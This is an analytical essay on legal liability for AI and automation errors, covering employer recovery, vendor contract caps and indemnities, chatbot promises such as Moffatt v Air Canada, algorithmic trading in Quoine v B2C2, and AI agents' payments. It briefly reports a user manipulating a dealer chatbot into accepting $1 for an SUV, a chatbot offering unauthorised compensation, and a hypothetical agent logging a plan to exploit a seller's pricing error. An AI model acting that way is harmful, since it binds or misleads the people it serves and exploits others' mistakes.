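An employer that has paid for an employee's mistake can, in principle, recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords held that he had to repay the damages. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had acted deliberately or colluded with someone. Under NHS policy, trusts do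 not recover the cost of negligence claims from their staff.

Other places have put similar limits into law. California employers must generally cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. German courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was. She pays nothing for slight carelessness but can be liable for most or all of the loss if she was grossly careless. A radiologist who relied too readily on software is therefore unlikely to face financial ruin.

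An employer's insurance does little to protect an employee's licence, her job and possibly her liberty. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, was working in an understaffed hospital in 2011 when a computer failure delayed test results for a six-year-old boy, who later died. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. The High Court removed her from the medical register in January 2018, and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision seven months later, after thousands of doctors had protested. The case did not involve AI, but it shows the limits of that insurance when both the employee and the hospital's systems have failed.

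Drivers of partly automated cars face the same risk. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and received probation.

### Workers injured by robots

Sometimes the machine injures a worker beside it. In the United States, an injured employee usually claims workers' compensation, which covers medical care and part of her lost wages whether or not anyone was careless. In return, she generally cannot sue her employer unless it harmed her deliberately or her state recognises some other exception. The scheme pays nothing for pain and suffering, which can be a large part of a tort award.

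This bargain covers only the employer, so the worker can still sue the robot's maker in negligence or product liability. Robert Williams worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In January 1979 an automated system for retrieving parts appeared to be giving wrong readings, and he climbed into the storage rack to fetch some castings by hand. A one-ton robot moving silently through the rack struck and killed him. His family sued the system's maker, Litton Industries, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million because the system lacked proper safety measures.

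The maker can therefore end up paying for an accident that the employer could have prevented more easily. Ford decided who went into the rack and whether to switch off the robot first. In many states, a maker in Litton's position can't recover from the employer unless the employer agreed to indemnify it when buying the robot. As warehouses and factories buy robots with AI that learns or plans for itself, the robots' vendors have good reason to ask for such an agreement.

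English workers can sue their employers, who owe them a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. Under the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, an employer also counts as negligent if a defect in equipment it provided injures a worker and someone, such as the manufacturer, was at fault for the defect. The employer pays and can pursue the vendor itself, so the worker doesn't have to sue the vendor. A worker who ignored a danger she knew about could receive less. In a comparable example from the Taskforce, someone follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it is hazardous, and Mishcon de Reya report that the Taskforce would expect a court to reduce the damages.

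### Is human oversight a liability shield?

Critics of human oversight say it often protects the company more than the public. Ben Green made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies require, so the policies make unreliable algorithms look acceptable and let agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Htin goes further, arguing that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty. Social workers who use risk scores, for example, face blame if they override a score and a child is hurt, or if they follow a score that turns out to be biased.

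How well a human supervisor protects a company from civil claims depends largely on whether the company employs her. An employee offers little protection, because her employer has to pay for her carelessness. A customer offers more, as when McGee's 67% share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed. An independent contractor, as many American hospital doctors are, can also protect the company, although courts sometimes hold a hospital liable for a doctor who appeared to be its employee. A company that wants this protection therefore has a reason to leave supervision to someone it doesn't employ.

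Supervision can arguably work if the company designs it properly. Mackworth's volunteers stayed much more accurate when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, which is roughly what a second person in Uber's car could have allowed. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made users think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, for instance by deciding for themselves first. These users followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But users also liked these designs least, so a company that cares about its users' ratings may not adopt them.

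Htin would build this into negligence law. A deploying firm would be careless if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do and training them for failures as well as normal use. On Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021, a fault in the automatic throttle left one engine producing more thrust than the other, and the pilots failed to check the engine instruments for several minutes. Htin thinks they might have recovered if they had practised handling that fault. Vendors would have to show that their systems can be supervised, and a court would presume negligence after an unexplained harm unless the vendor had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

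The training requirement is sensible, but the defence could reward vendors for paperwork. A company can document every step of a risk standard and still have supervisors who catch almost no errors. Testing the supervisors would be better. Airport security systems already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices.

A hospital could do the same with scans. The invented hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could slip in 500 old ones containing bleeds that the software had missed. At $8 a scan, the extra reading would cost about $4,000. The hospital could then estimate, to within about four percentage points, what share of such misses its human check catches. It would learn almost nothing by waiting for the two harmful misses a year that occur naturally. A patient's lawyers could ask for the results, which would make the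 test less attractive. But a hospital that never ran such a cheap test would have trouble arguing that it had taken reasonable care.

Carmakers can't plant pedestrians on a public road to test drivers, but they can use cameras to check where drivers are looking, block the system on unsuitable roads, and suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly ignore warnings. Victor's experiment suggests that some attentive drivers would still crash because they trust the car too much. But McGee was looking for his phone, and his car had recorded his inattention 23 times.

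## Contracts between AI vendors and the firms that buy from them

A hospital that has to compensate a patient for a missed bleed will want the software's vendor to share the cost. How much it can recover depends mainly on its contract with the vendor. Vendors of specialised medical software seldom publish their contracts, but the largest sellers of general-purpose AI do, and many specialised products run on those sellers' models. Big customers can often negotiate better terms than the published ones.

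### What the vendor promises

A vendor's description of its service may rule out the use that went wrong. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, its services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Under a separate clause, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must exercise their own professional judgment about each patient and may not use it to analyse medical images.

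A hospital that broke its contract with OpenAI by using the service to check head scans would have trouble blaming OpenAI for a missed bleed. It might even owe OpenAI money, because the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires business customers to cover other people's claims against OpenAI if they arise from a use that violates the agreement, with no cap on the amount.

A warranty is a contractual promise about what a product is or does. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its Claude models "as is", with no promise that the outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". They also disclaim implied warranties, which are promises that the law reads into a sale unless the parties agree otherwise, such as a promise that the product is fit for its purpose. OpenAI went slightly further in 2025 by promising that its services would match their documentation in all material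 respects. Because neither company promised that its outputs would always be right, a customer harmed by a rare error will struggle to show that either broke a promise.

Even a real accuracy warranty does little about long-tail failures. Suppose 5% of the invented hospital's 100,000 scans contain a bleed, and the vendor guarantees that its software will catch 95% of them. The software could miss 250 of the 5,000 bleeds each year without breaking the guarantee, and the two extra harmful misses could easily be among them. The hospital would do better to ask for separate guarantees on difficult categories, such as older blood, and for prompt notice of any failure that another hospital reports. Such notice could have saved the patient with the shunt if another hospital had reported the same failure first.

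### Who has to check

Vendors also make customers responsible for checking the AI's output. Anthropic requires customers to decide whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", and to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI makes customers who use its agents responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

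After a rare error, such a clause helps the vendor whether or not anybody checked. If nobody did, the hospital failed to do what it had agreed to. If a radiologist checked and also missed the bleed, the vendor will argue that her reading caused the harm. Neither company's clause depends on whether a person could realistically have caught the error, so the hospital can have a duty that its staff can't perform reliably. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to settle in advance how human review affects the vendor's liability, and to keep records of the reviews.

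### A $4 million judgment

If the vendor did break a promise, two more clauses limit what the hospital can recover. The first excludes certain categories of loss. Anthropic's terms exclude indirect and consequential losses, lost profits, and the cost of buying substitute services. The exclusion for substitute services could prevent the hospital from recovering the cost of having an outside firm re-read a year of scans.

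It is less clear whether damages the hospital paid to a patient are a consequential loss. English courts have usually read that phrase narrowly, so they might treat the damages as a direct result of selling a hospital a bleed detector that doesn't work. American courts are more likely to call them consequential, in which case the hospital would recover nothing.

The second clause caps liability. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and OpenAI used much the same limit in 2025, with an exception for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

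Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient $4 million, and the hospital's contract with its AI vendor caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, which are $500,000. However badly the vendor performed, the hospital must cover at least $3.5 million itself, and often more. If the vendor never promised accuracy, the hospital may recover nothing. If the cap counts only fees already paid, and the hospital pays monthly, the cap for an error two months into the contract is about $83,000. And if the cap covers the vendor's total liability, as OpenAI's did, a second $4 million judgment in the same year would leave the hospital paying $7.5 million of the $8 million total.

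### Indemnities in both directions

An indemnity would help the hospital most, because the vendor would take over the patient's claim and pay any judgment. Anthropic gives its customers an indemnity with no cap, but only for claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. OpenAI and Microsoft offer similar indemnities for outputs. A vendor would therefore generally have to pay the copyright owner if its model copied a protected article into a hospital's leaflet, but the hospital would have to pay the patient if the model put a wrong dose in it. Vendors presumably accept the copyright risk because it worries every customer and because they know more than their customers about what their models were trained on.

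Other indemnities protect the vendor. In its terms for online services, Microsoft defines a "High-Risk Use" as one in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Checking head scans would qualify. A customer who uses the services this way does so "at its own risk" and must cover any resulting claims against Microsoft, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. The amount the customer owes is not capped. If the patient sued Microsoft and won $1 million, the hospital would have to reimburse Microsoft for both the award and its legal fees.

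### How common these terms are

TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts, compared AI vendors' terms with those of online software vendors generally. Mack published the results in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Stanford Law School, March 2025).

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
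| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

Mack calls the AI contracts a sampling but doesn't say how many there were or how TermScout chose them. If there were 100, the margin of error on the 88% figure would be about six percentage points, so most of the gap in the first row could be due to chance. The gaps in the last two rows are much larger. Caps are normal in software contracts, and AI vendors seem to differ from other software vendors more in how little they promise. Mack also writes that AI vendors often set their caps below industry norms, but gives no amounts.

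The figures are almost two years old, and the biggest vendors may offer better terms than those in the sample. For example, Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to its service, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement included the documentation warranty.

### What buyers obtained in 2026

Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports seeing more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor outputs. Shelkey, who negotiates such deals at the law firm Morgan Lewis, thinks bargaining power is slowly shifting towards buyers, at least where AI performs critical tasks. But vendors are resisting some of these terms, and Shelkey doesn't say how many deals include them.

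Most other writing by lawyers advises buyers on what to ask for, so it is weaker evidence of what they get. A National Law Review article recommends capping liability at a multiple of the fees, with a higher "supercap" for particular kinds of harm, such as injury to third parties. It also recommends exempting indemnities from the cap altogether, but acknowledges that a vendor may refuse to indemnify a customer for inaccurate outputs. The customer can then cite that refusal when bargaining for better error detection or human review.

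Healthcare lawyers give similar advice. Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) advises hospitals to negotiate their licences carefully, and Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends strong indemnities because AI errors can lead to missed diagnoses. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* recommends liability caps that reflect the clinical risk instead of standard software terms. Vendors, however, typically try to disclaim responsibility for outputs, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* notes that they also tend to present their products as mere tools.

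The stakes are large in the example of the $4 million judgment:

| Contract terms ($ million) | Most the vendor pays | Least the hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| No promise of accuracy | 0 | 4.0 |
| Broken promise, cap of one year's fees | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Broken promise, supercap of five years' fees | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncapped indemnity for patients' injuries | 4.0 | 0 |

The table assumes that the vendor can pay and that no other clause excludes the loss.

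A buyer may find it easier to negotiate access to records than a higher liability cap. In Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, points out that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. Without those records, the hospital may be unable to prove that the vendor broke the contract, in which case a higher cap would not help.

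### Why tort seldom rescues the buyer

A hospital that recovers little under its contract might try suing the vendor in negligence. The main obstacle is the rule on pure economic loss. The patient was physically injured, but the hospital lost only the money it paid her and suffered no damage to its own property.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how the English rule works. Contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the cable that powered a steel factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. The factory could not recover the profit on four more batches it would have processed if the power had stayed on, because that loss didn't follow from damage to its property.

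American courts apply a similar rule to defective products. In *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on four supertankers malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue the manufacturer in tort, because commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties. The Court was applying maritime law, but most states have a comparable rule. Its reasoning is less convincing for a small clinic that must accept a vendor's standard terms than for a company that charters supertankers.

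Courts make an exception where the defendant took responsibility for information that the claimant relied on. The House of Lords recognised it in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), where a bank had given a careless credit reference. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A vendor that disclaims accuracy can make much the same argument.

In England and Wales, a hospital can avoid the rule by claiming a contribution from a vendor that is itself liable to the patient, although a contract can also restrict this right. Even if the hospital can sue in tort, the contract's liability cap may still apply. Anthropic's cap, for example, covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

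### What a contract cannot exclude

None of these terms limits what the patient can claim, because she never agreed to them. If she has a good claim against the vendor in negligence or product liability, she can sue it for the full $4 million. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes her.

After an injured patient has been to court, an indemnity can move the loss from the vendor back to the hospital. In England and Wales, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops businesses from excluding or limiting liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. But in *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that this ban protects victims and doesn't stop businesses from agreeing among themselves who pays. A company had hired out an excavator with its driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The court enforced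 a clause that made the customer reimburse the company for the damages it owed the man's widow. Microsoft's clause on high-risk use works in much the same way.

The 1977 Act also requires exclusions and caps in a vendor's standard terms to be reasonable. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. It claimed more than £1 million under a contract that capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance and the council had little chance of finding better terms elsewhere. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap at the contract price, because two experienced businesses of similar bargaining power had negotiated the deal. A hospital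 that accepted a vendor's standard terms without negotiating has a better argument against a cap than one whose lawyers negotiated the contract.

Some British customers may not be able to rely on the Act. Irish law governs Anthropic's standard contracts with customers in the UK, and the Act generally doesn't apply to a contract under foreign law unless the parties chose that law mainly to avoid it.

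American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable (grossly unfair) term, but they seldom do so for businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but a limit on commercial losses is not. In 2025 California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but that will rarely help after an AI error. The exception for gross negligence in OpenAI's 2025 agreement is more promising. A hospital might be able to rely on a similar exception if the vendor had ignored repeated reports of the same failure.

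### Colorado's ban on some indemnities

From 1 January 2027, Colorado law will void contract terms that make an AI developer or a deploying firm cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions. The rule, in section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws over decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services. Courts will divide fault between the developer and the deploying firm according to how much each was to blame.

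Suppose a vendor's software causes a bank to discriminate against some loan applicants, their damages total $1 million, and a court finds the vendor 60% at fault. The vendor would owe $600,000 and could not enforce a clause requiring the bank to reimburse it. The section does not affect other contract terms, and both companies can still buy insurance.

The vendor is liable only if the bank used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If the bank used it in some other way, and the vendor had made the disclosures the law requires, the ban on indemnities doesn't protect the bank either. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that vendors will define intended uses more clearly in their contracts as a result. The contract's description of the service, which many buyers probably skim, will then matter more.

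Goodwin also reads the law as ruling out joint and several liability. However, the section creates no such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so a claimant who could already recover full damages from one defendant may still be able to do so.

Section 6-1-1707 won't help a hospital that has paid for a missed bleed, because the patient's claim is for injury, not discrimination. It's also unclear how far the section applies to medical software. The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees from sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706, which include the definitions 6-1-1707 depends on, but not from 6-1-1707 itself. A court may have to decide what the legislature meant.

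### Do vendors need caps?

Anthropic describes its limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain", which implies that customers would pay more without them. They probably would, but the increase might be modest. Suppose each hospital pays its vendor $500,000 a year and faces one $4 million judgment every 50 years because of the vendor's errors, an average of $80,000 a year. With a cap of one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $10,000 of that average and the hospital pays the other $70,000. Removing the cap should then add about $70,000 to the annual fee, or 14%, plus something for the vendor's risk. The hospital would exchange an occasional loss of $3.5 million for a predictable expense. A vendor with 100 such customers would face about two judgments a year, which it could budget for. The effect on price therefore justifies charging more for extra cover, but it is a poor reason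 to refuse to offer it.

This calculation assumes that judgments are independent of one another. If a bad update led to a $4 million judgment at each of the 100 hospitals, an uncapped vendor would owe $400 million, eight times its annual fees. It might go bankrupt and leave most of the hospitals unpaid, whereas 100 hospitals with their own insurance could probably absorb the losses. That is a serious argument for limiting what a vendor owes for any one event across all its customers, but it doesn't justify a $500,000 limit on an isolated error.

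Vendors also don't know what their customers will do with a general-purpose product. Microsoft warns that customers may use its technologies "in new and innovative ways" and must consider whether each use is safe. This argument is persuasive when one hospital uses a model to write menus and another uses it to check doses, because the vendor can't set a price for a risk it doesn't know about. A vendor that sells software only for finding bleeds can't make this argument. Vendors can also promise a success rate, which customers can measure at least for common errors, although according to Mack, vendors argue that AI is too probabilistic for rigid warranties.

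The buyer's control over checking is a better argument for capping the vendor's liability. A hospital with a complete indemnity would have less reason to spend $0.8 million a year on a human check. But a cap is a crude way to keep the hospital careful, because it leaves the hospital with most of a large loss even if its checking was excellent. The hospital could instead pay the first $250,000 of each judgment and the vendor the rest, provided that the hospital's staff had caught an agreed share of the bleeds in old scans planted among their new ones. This would resemble the compromise that De Chiara and colleagues modelled, in which the vendor is liable only if the expert checked. The planted scans would make the checking easier to verify.

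Buyers also have little control over a failure like the shunt problem, because only the vendor is likely to see the pattern across its customers. A vendor that has not promised accuracy has almost no financial reason under its contracts to look for one, so pressure has to come from patients' claims or from customers who might leave. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its eye-disease software, where the vendors' other arguments are weakest because the product has one known use and makes the diagnosis itself.

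## Promises and transactions an AI system gets wrong

A chatbot can offer a refund that nobody at the company approved, and an AI agent can buy a ticket that its user didn't want. Contract law can hold the company to the refund and the user to the purchase, because it gives more weight to what a party communicated than to what it privately intended.

### Why a firm answers for its software

In England and Wales and in the United States, an offer generally means what a reasonable person receiving it would take it to mean, so a firm that deals with customers through a machine takes the risk of what the machine displays. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal treated a car park's ticket machine as making the owner's offer, and conditions posted inside came too late to bind a driver who already had his ticket. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeals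 court held an insurer to its computer's reinstatement of a lapsed policy, which then covered an accident that had already happened. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach to an airline's booking system in 2012, holding that the system's declarations come from the airline, not the computer, and that their meaning depends on how a person would read them.

A firm can escape a contract if the customer knew that the offer was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English case, a seller quoted a price for hare skins per pound instead of per piece, which cut the price by about two thirds. The buyer couldn't enforce the deal because the two sides had been negotiating by the piece, so he must have noticed the mistake. American courts sometimes release a firm even when the customer didn't know. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court released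 a car dealer from an advertised price that was $12,000 too low because it thought enforcing the price would be unconscionable.

These rules protect firms against absurd errors. In December 2023 a visitor told the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree with whatever customers said, and then got it to accept $1 for a large SUV. He could hardly have claimed in court that he thought the offer was genuine. But language models also make plausible mistakes, such as offering a 15% discount instead of 10%, that a customer has no reason to doubt.

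### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But its answer linked to a page that said nobody could apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days, and got no refund.

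Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

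The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the answer was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal found all of this proved, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

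Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned other legal academics that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The decision left the hardest question open because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody considered how often it was wrong. A firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and that this was one bad answer in 10,000. That argument could defeat a negligence claim, but it would be no defence if the answer was a term of the contract.

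English customers have better options than Moffatt did. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a firm whose false statement led someone into a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement was true. An airline could hardly prove this about an answer that contradicted its own published policy, even if its chatbot rarely made mistakes. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can also become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account.

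The amount a customer can recover also depends on whether the claim is in tort or contract. Tort damages are meant to put customers where they would have been without the wrong answer, while contract damages are meant to give them what the firm promised. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. But a customer who would have flown anyway lost nothing by believing the chatbot, and should get the discount only in contract. The tribunal blurred this distinction by treating the bereavement fare as the flight's market value, which in effect gave Moffatt the promised discount.

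The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case reported in January 2026. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university campus and got a wrong answer. When he objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan if the answer turned out to be wrong. He sued the developer and lost. The court reasoned that an AI system cannot make a binding promise of its own, that the developer had not used this one to express its intentions, and that a user could not reasonably rely on such an offer. The two rulings are compatible because Air Canada deployed its chatbot to answer questions about its tickets, whereas the Chinese developer had not deployed its chatbot to negotiate compensation.

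A developer can still be responsible under laws other than contract law for a general chatbot's false statements. In September 2025, in a case about the reputation of the campaign group Campact, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, made a false claim about who funds the group.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

If both sides use software, a deal may be done before anyone notices a mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where its own program placed many of the orders. In April 2017 that program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. With few orders left, the platform wrongly calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

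B2C2, a trading firm, offered the best price. Its program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had data on too few orders. B2C2 sold the customers about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, they would have paid about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

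Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial judge accepted that the customers had believed the platform had safeguards against such trades. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The Singapore Court of Appeal examined the programmer's knowledge. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the program's offer, and that he had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The appeal court also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who learns of a problem and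 leaves the program running can't rely on his earlier innocence. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect the firm in a thin market and had not planned to exploit anyone. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that Quoine lost by four judges to one and was liable for reversing the trades.

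Lord Mance, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have let the reversal stand because any reasonable trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, B2C2 shouldn't keep a windfall merely because it had left trading to a computer.

### From fixed code to learned models

The majority's test suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's programmer had picked the price of 10 bitcoin himself, and a judge could ask him why. When an agent built on a language model quotes a price, no person has picked it. The vendor's engineers don't know what the model will trade, and the trader who deploys it may have written only a short instruction to buy ether cheaply. None of them would know that a particular offer could attract only a mistaken buyer.

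They would all know, however, that an agent told to find bargains will sometimes profit from other people's mistakes. As with foreseeability in negligence, the result depends on how broadly a court describes what someone knew. Almost every bargain an agent makes is open to challenge if general knowledge is enough, but almost none is if the programmer must have known about this type of trade.

An agent may also leave evidence that B2C2's program could not. Its log might contain a note that a price looks like an error and that it should buy before the seller corrects it. If no employee reads the log, a test based on human knowledge ignores the most revealing evidence, which gives firms a reason not to read their logs. Lord Mance's approach avoids this problem because it depends on how the trade would have looked to a reasonable person. It makes traders less certain that a completed trade is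 final, but that certainty is least important when the error is as large as a price 250 times too high.

The United Nations trade law commission's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting takes a similar approach. Under one provision, a party can't rely on an automated action if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. *Quoine* does not bind courts in England or the United States, though English judges often consider Singapore decisions.

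### Agents that buy for a customer

American states had rules for purchases by software well before people could delegate shopping to a language model. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is now in force in every state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person on either side knew what they had done or saw the terms. The drafters' comments raise the possibility that artificial intelligence might one day make such programs autonomous.

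The Act also lets an individual undo an error she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the seller's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The rule works well for somebody who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. It works badly when her own agent makes the error, because she didn't make it herself and the agent probably clicked through a confirmation page. The ordinary law of mistake still applies, but it seldom helps her unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

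### Authorised and unauthorised payments

A customer who can't undo a purchase may hope to get the money back from her bank. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E usually limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 or $500, depending on how quickly she reports the problem. But if she gave someone her card or login, transfers by that person count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them, even if they go beyond what she allowed. The regulator's examples of such a person are a relative and a co-worker. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that no court or regulator seems to have tested this reading on an AI agent.

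The CBA, an association of American retail banks, has argued that the limit may not apply when agents are involved. The association has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is probably right about agents that misread their instructions, because the customer either made the payment herself, if the agent is her tool, or gave access to the company it belongs to, such as Meta.

American banks have started to address AI agents' errors in their terms. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an AI agent on its systems responsible for the agent's errors, including when the agent exceeds its authority. The terms also preserve the bank's legal responsibilities to clients, so they shouldn't remove any statutory protection. JPMorgan had the clause on agents in place by September 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive,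 said in October that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts altogether.

Under the terms that Citi (2026) added in November, a customer who gives an AI agent her login is responsible for what the agent does, and for what anyone else does with that login if it leaks. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) has a milder term, under which requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

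Citi's clause on leaked logins looks vulnerable. If a thief steals the login from the agent's provider, the customer didn't give it to the thief, and the federal Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights by contract. Citi makes an exception for applicable law in its sentence about the agent's own errors, but not in the one about leaked logins. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation over agents' transactions. The Act protects only consumers, so a small business whose agent pays the wrong supplier depends far more on its agreement with the bank.

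In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank agreed. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, apart from the first €50 or £35 in some cases, but a grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss. A bank would probably argue that giving a login to an unapproved AI agent was grossly negligent. If the customer approved the payment on her own phone, she would have trouble claiming it was unauthorised.

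Bill Demchak, who runs the American bank PNC, thinks AI developers should pay for such accidents, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). The banks' terms stop the customer from passing the loss to the bank but don't make the developer pay, so she is left to recover it from the developer if she can.

### A refundable fare

Suppose an American customer tells her AI agent to book a refundable flight. The refundable fare is $600, but the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $450. Two weeks later she falls ill and cancels. With the right ticket she would have got her money back, so the error cost her $450.

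Her claim against the airline is weak. The website described the fare correctly, and the airline had no way of knowing what she had told her agent. Arguing that the agent had authority to buy only refundable tickets would probably fail, because the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. A court would probably treat the purchase like an order she had mistyped. Her best protection was a federal rule that airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the flight is at least a week away, but she needed to check the ticket that day to use it.

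She would have a better case if the airline's website had wrongly labelled the fare as refundable. That would resemble *Moffatt*, except that the AI agent read the false statement and she did not. A court would have to decide whether she can rely on a statement that only her software read. It would be odd if she couldn't, since the airline can make promises through its own software.

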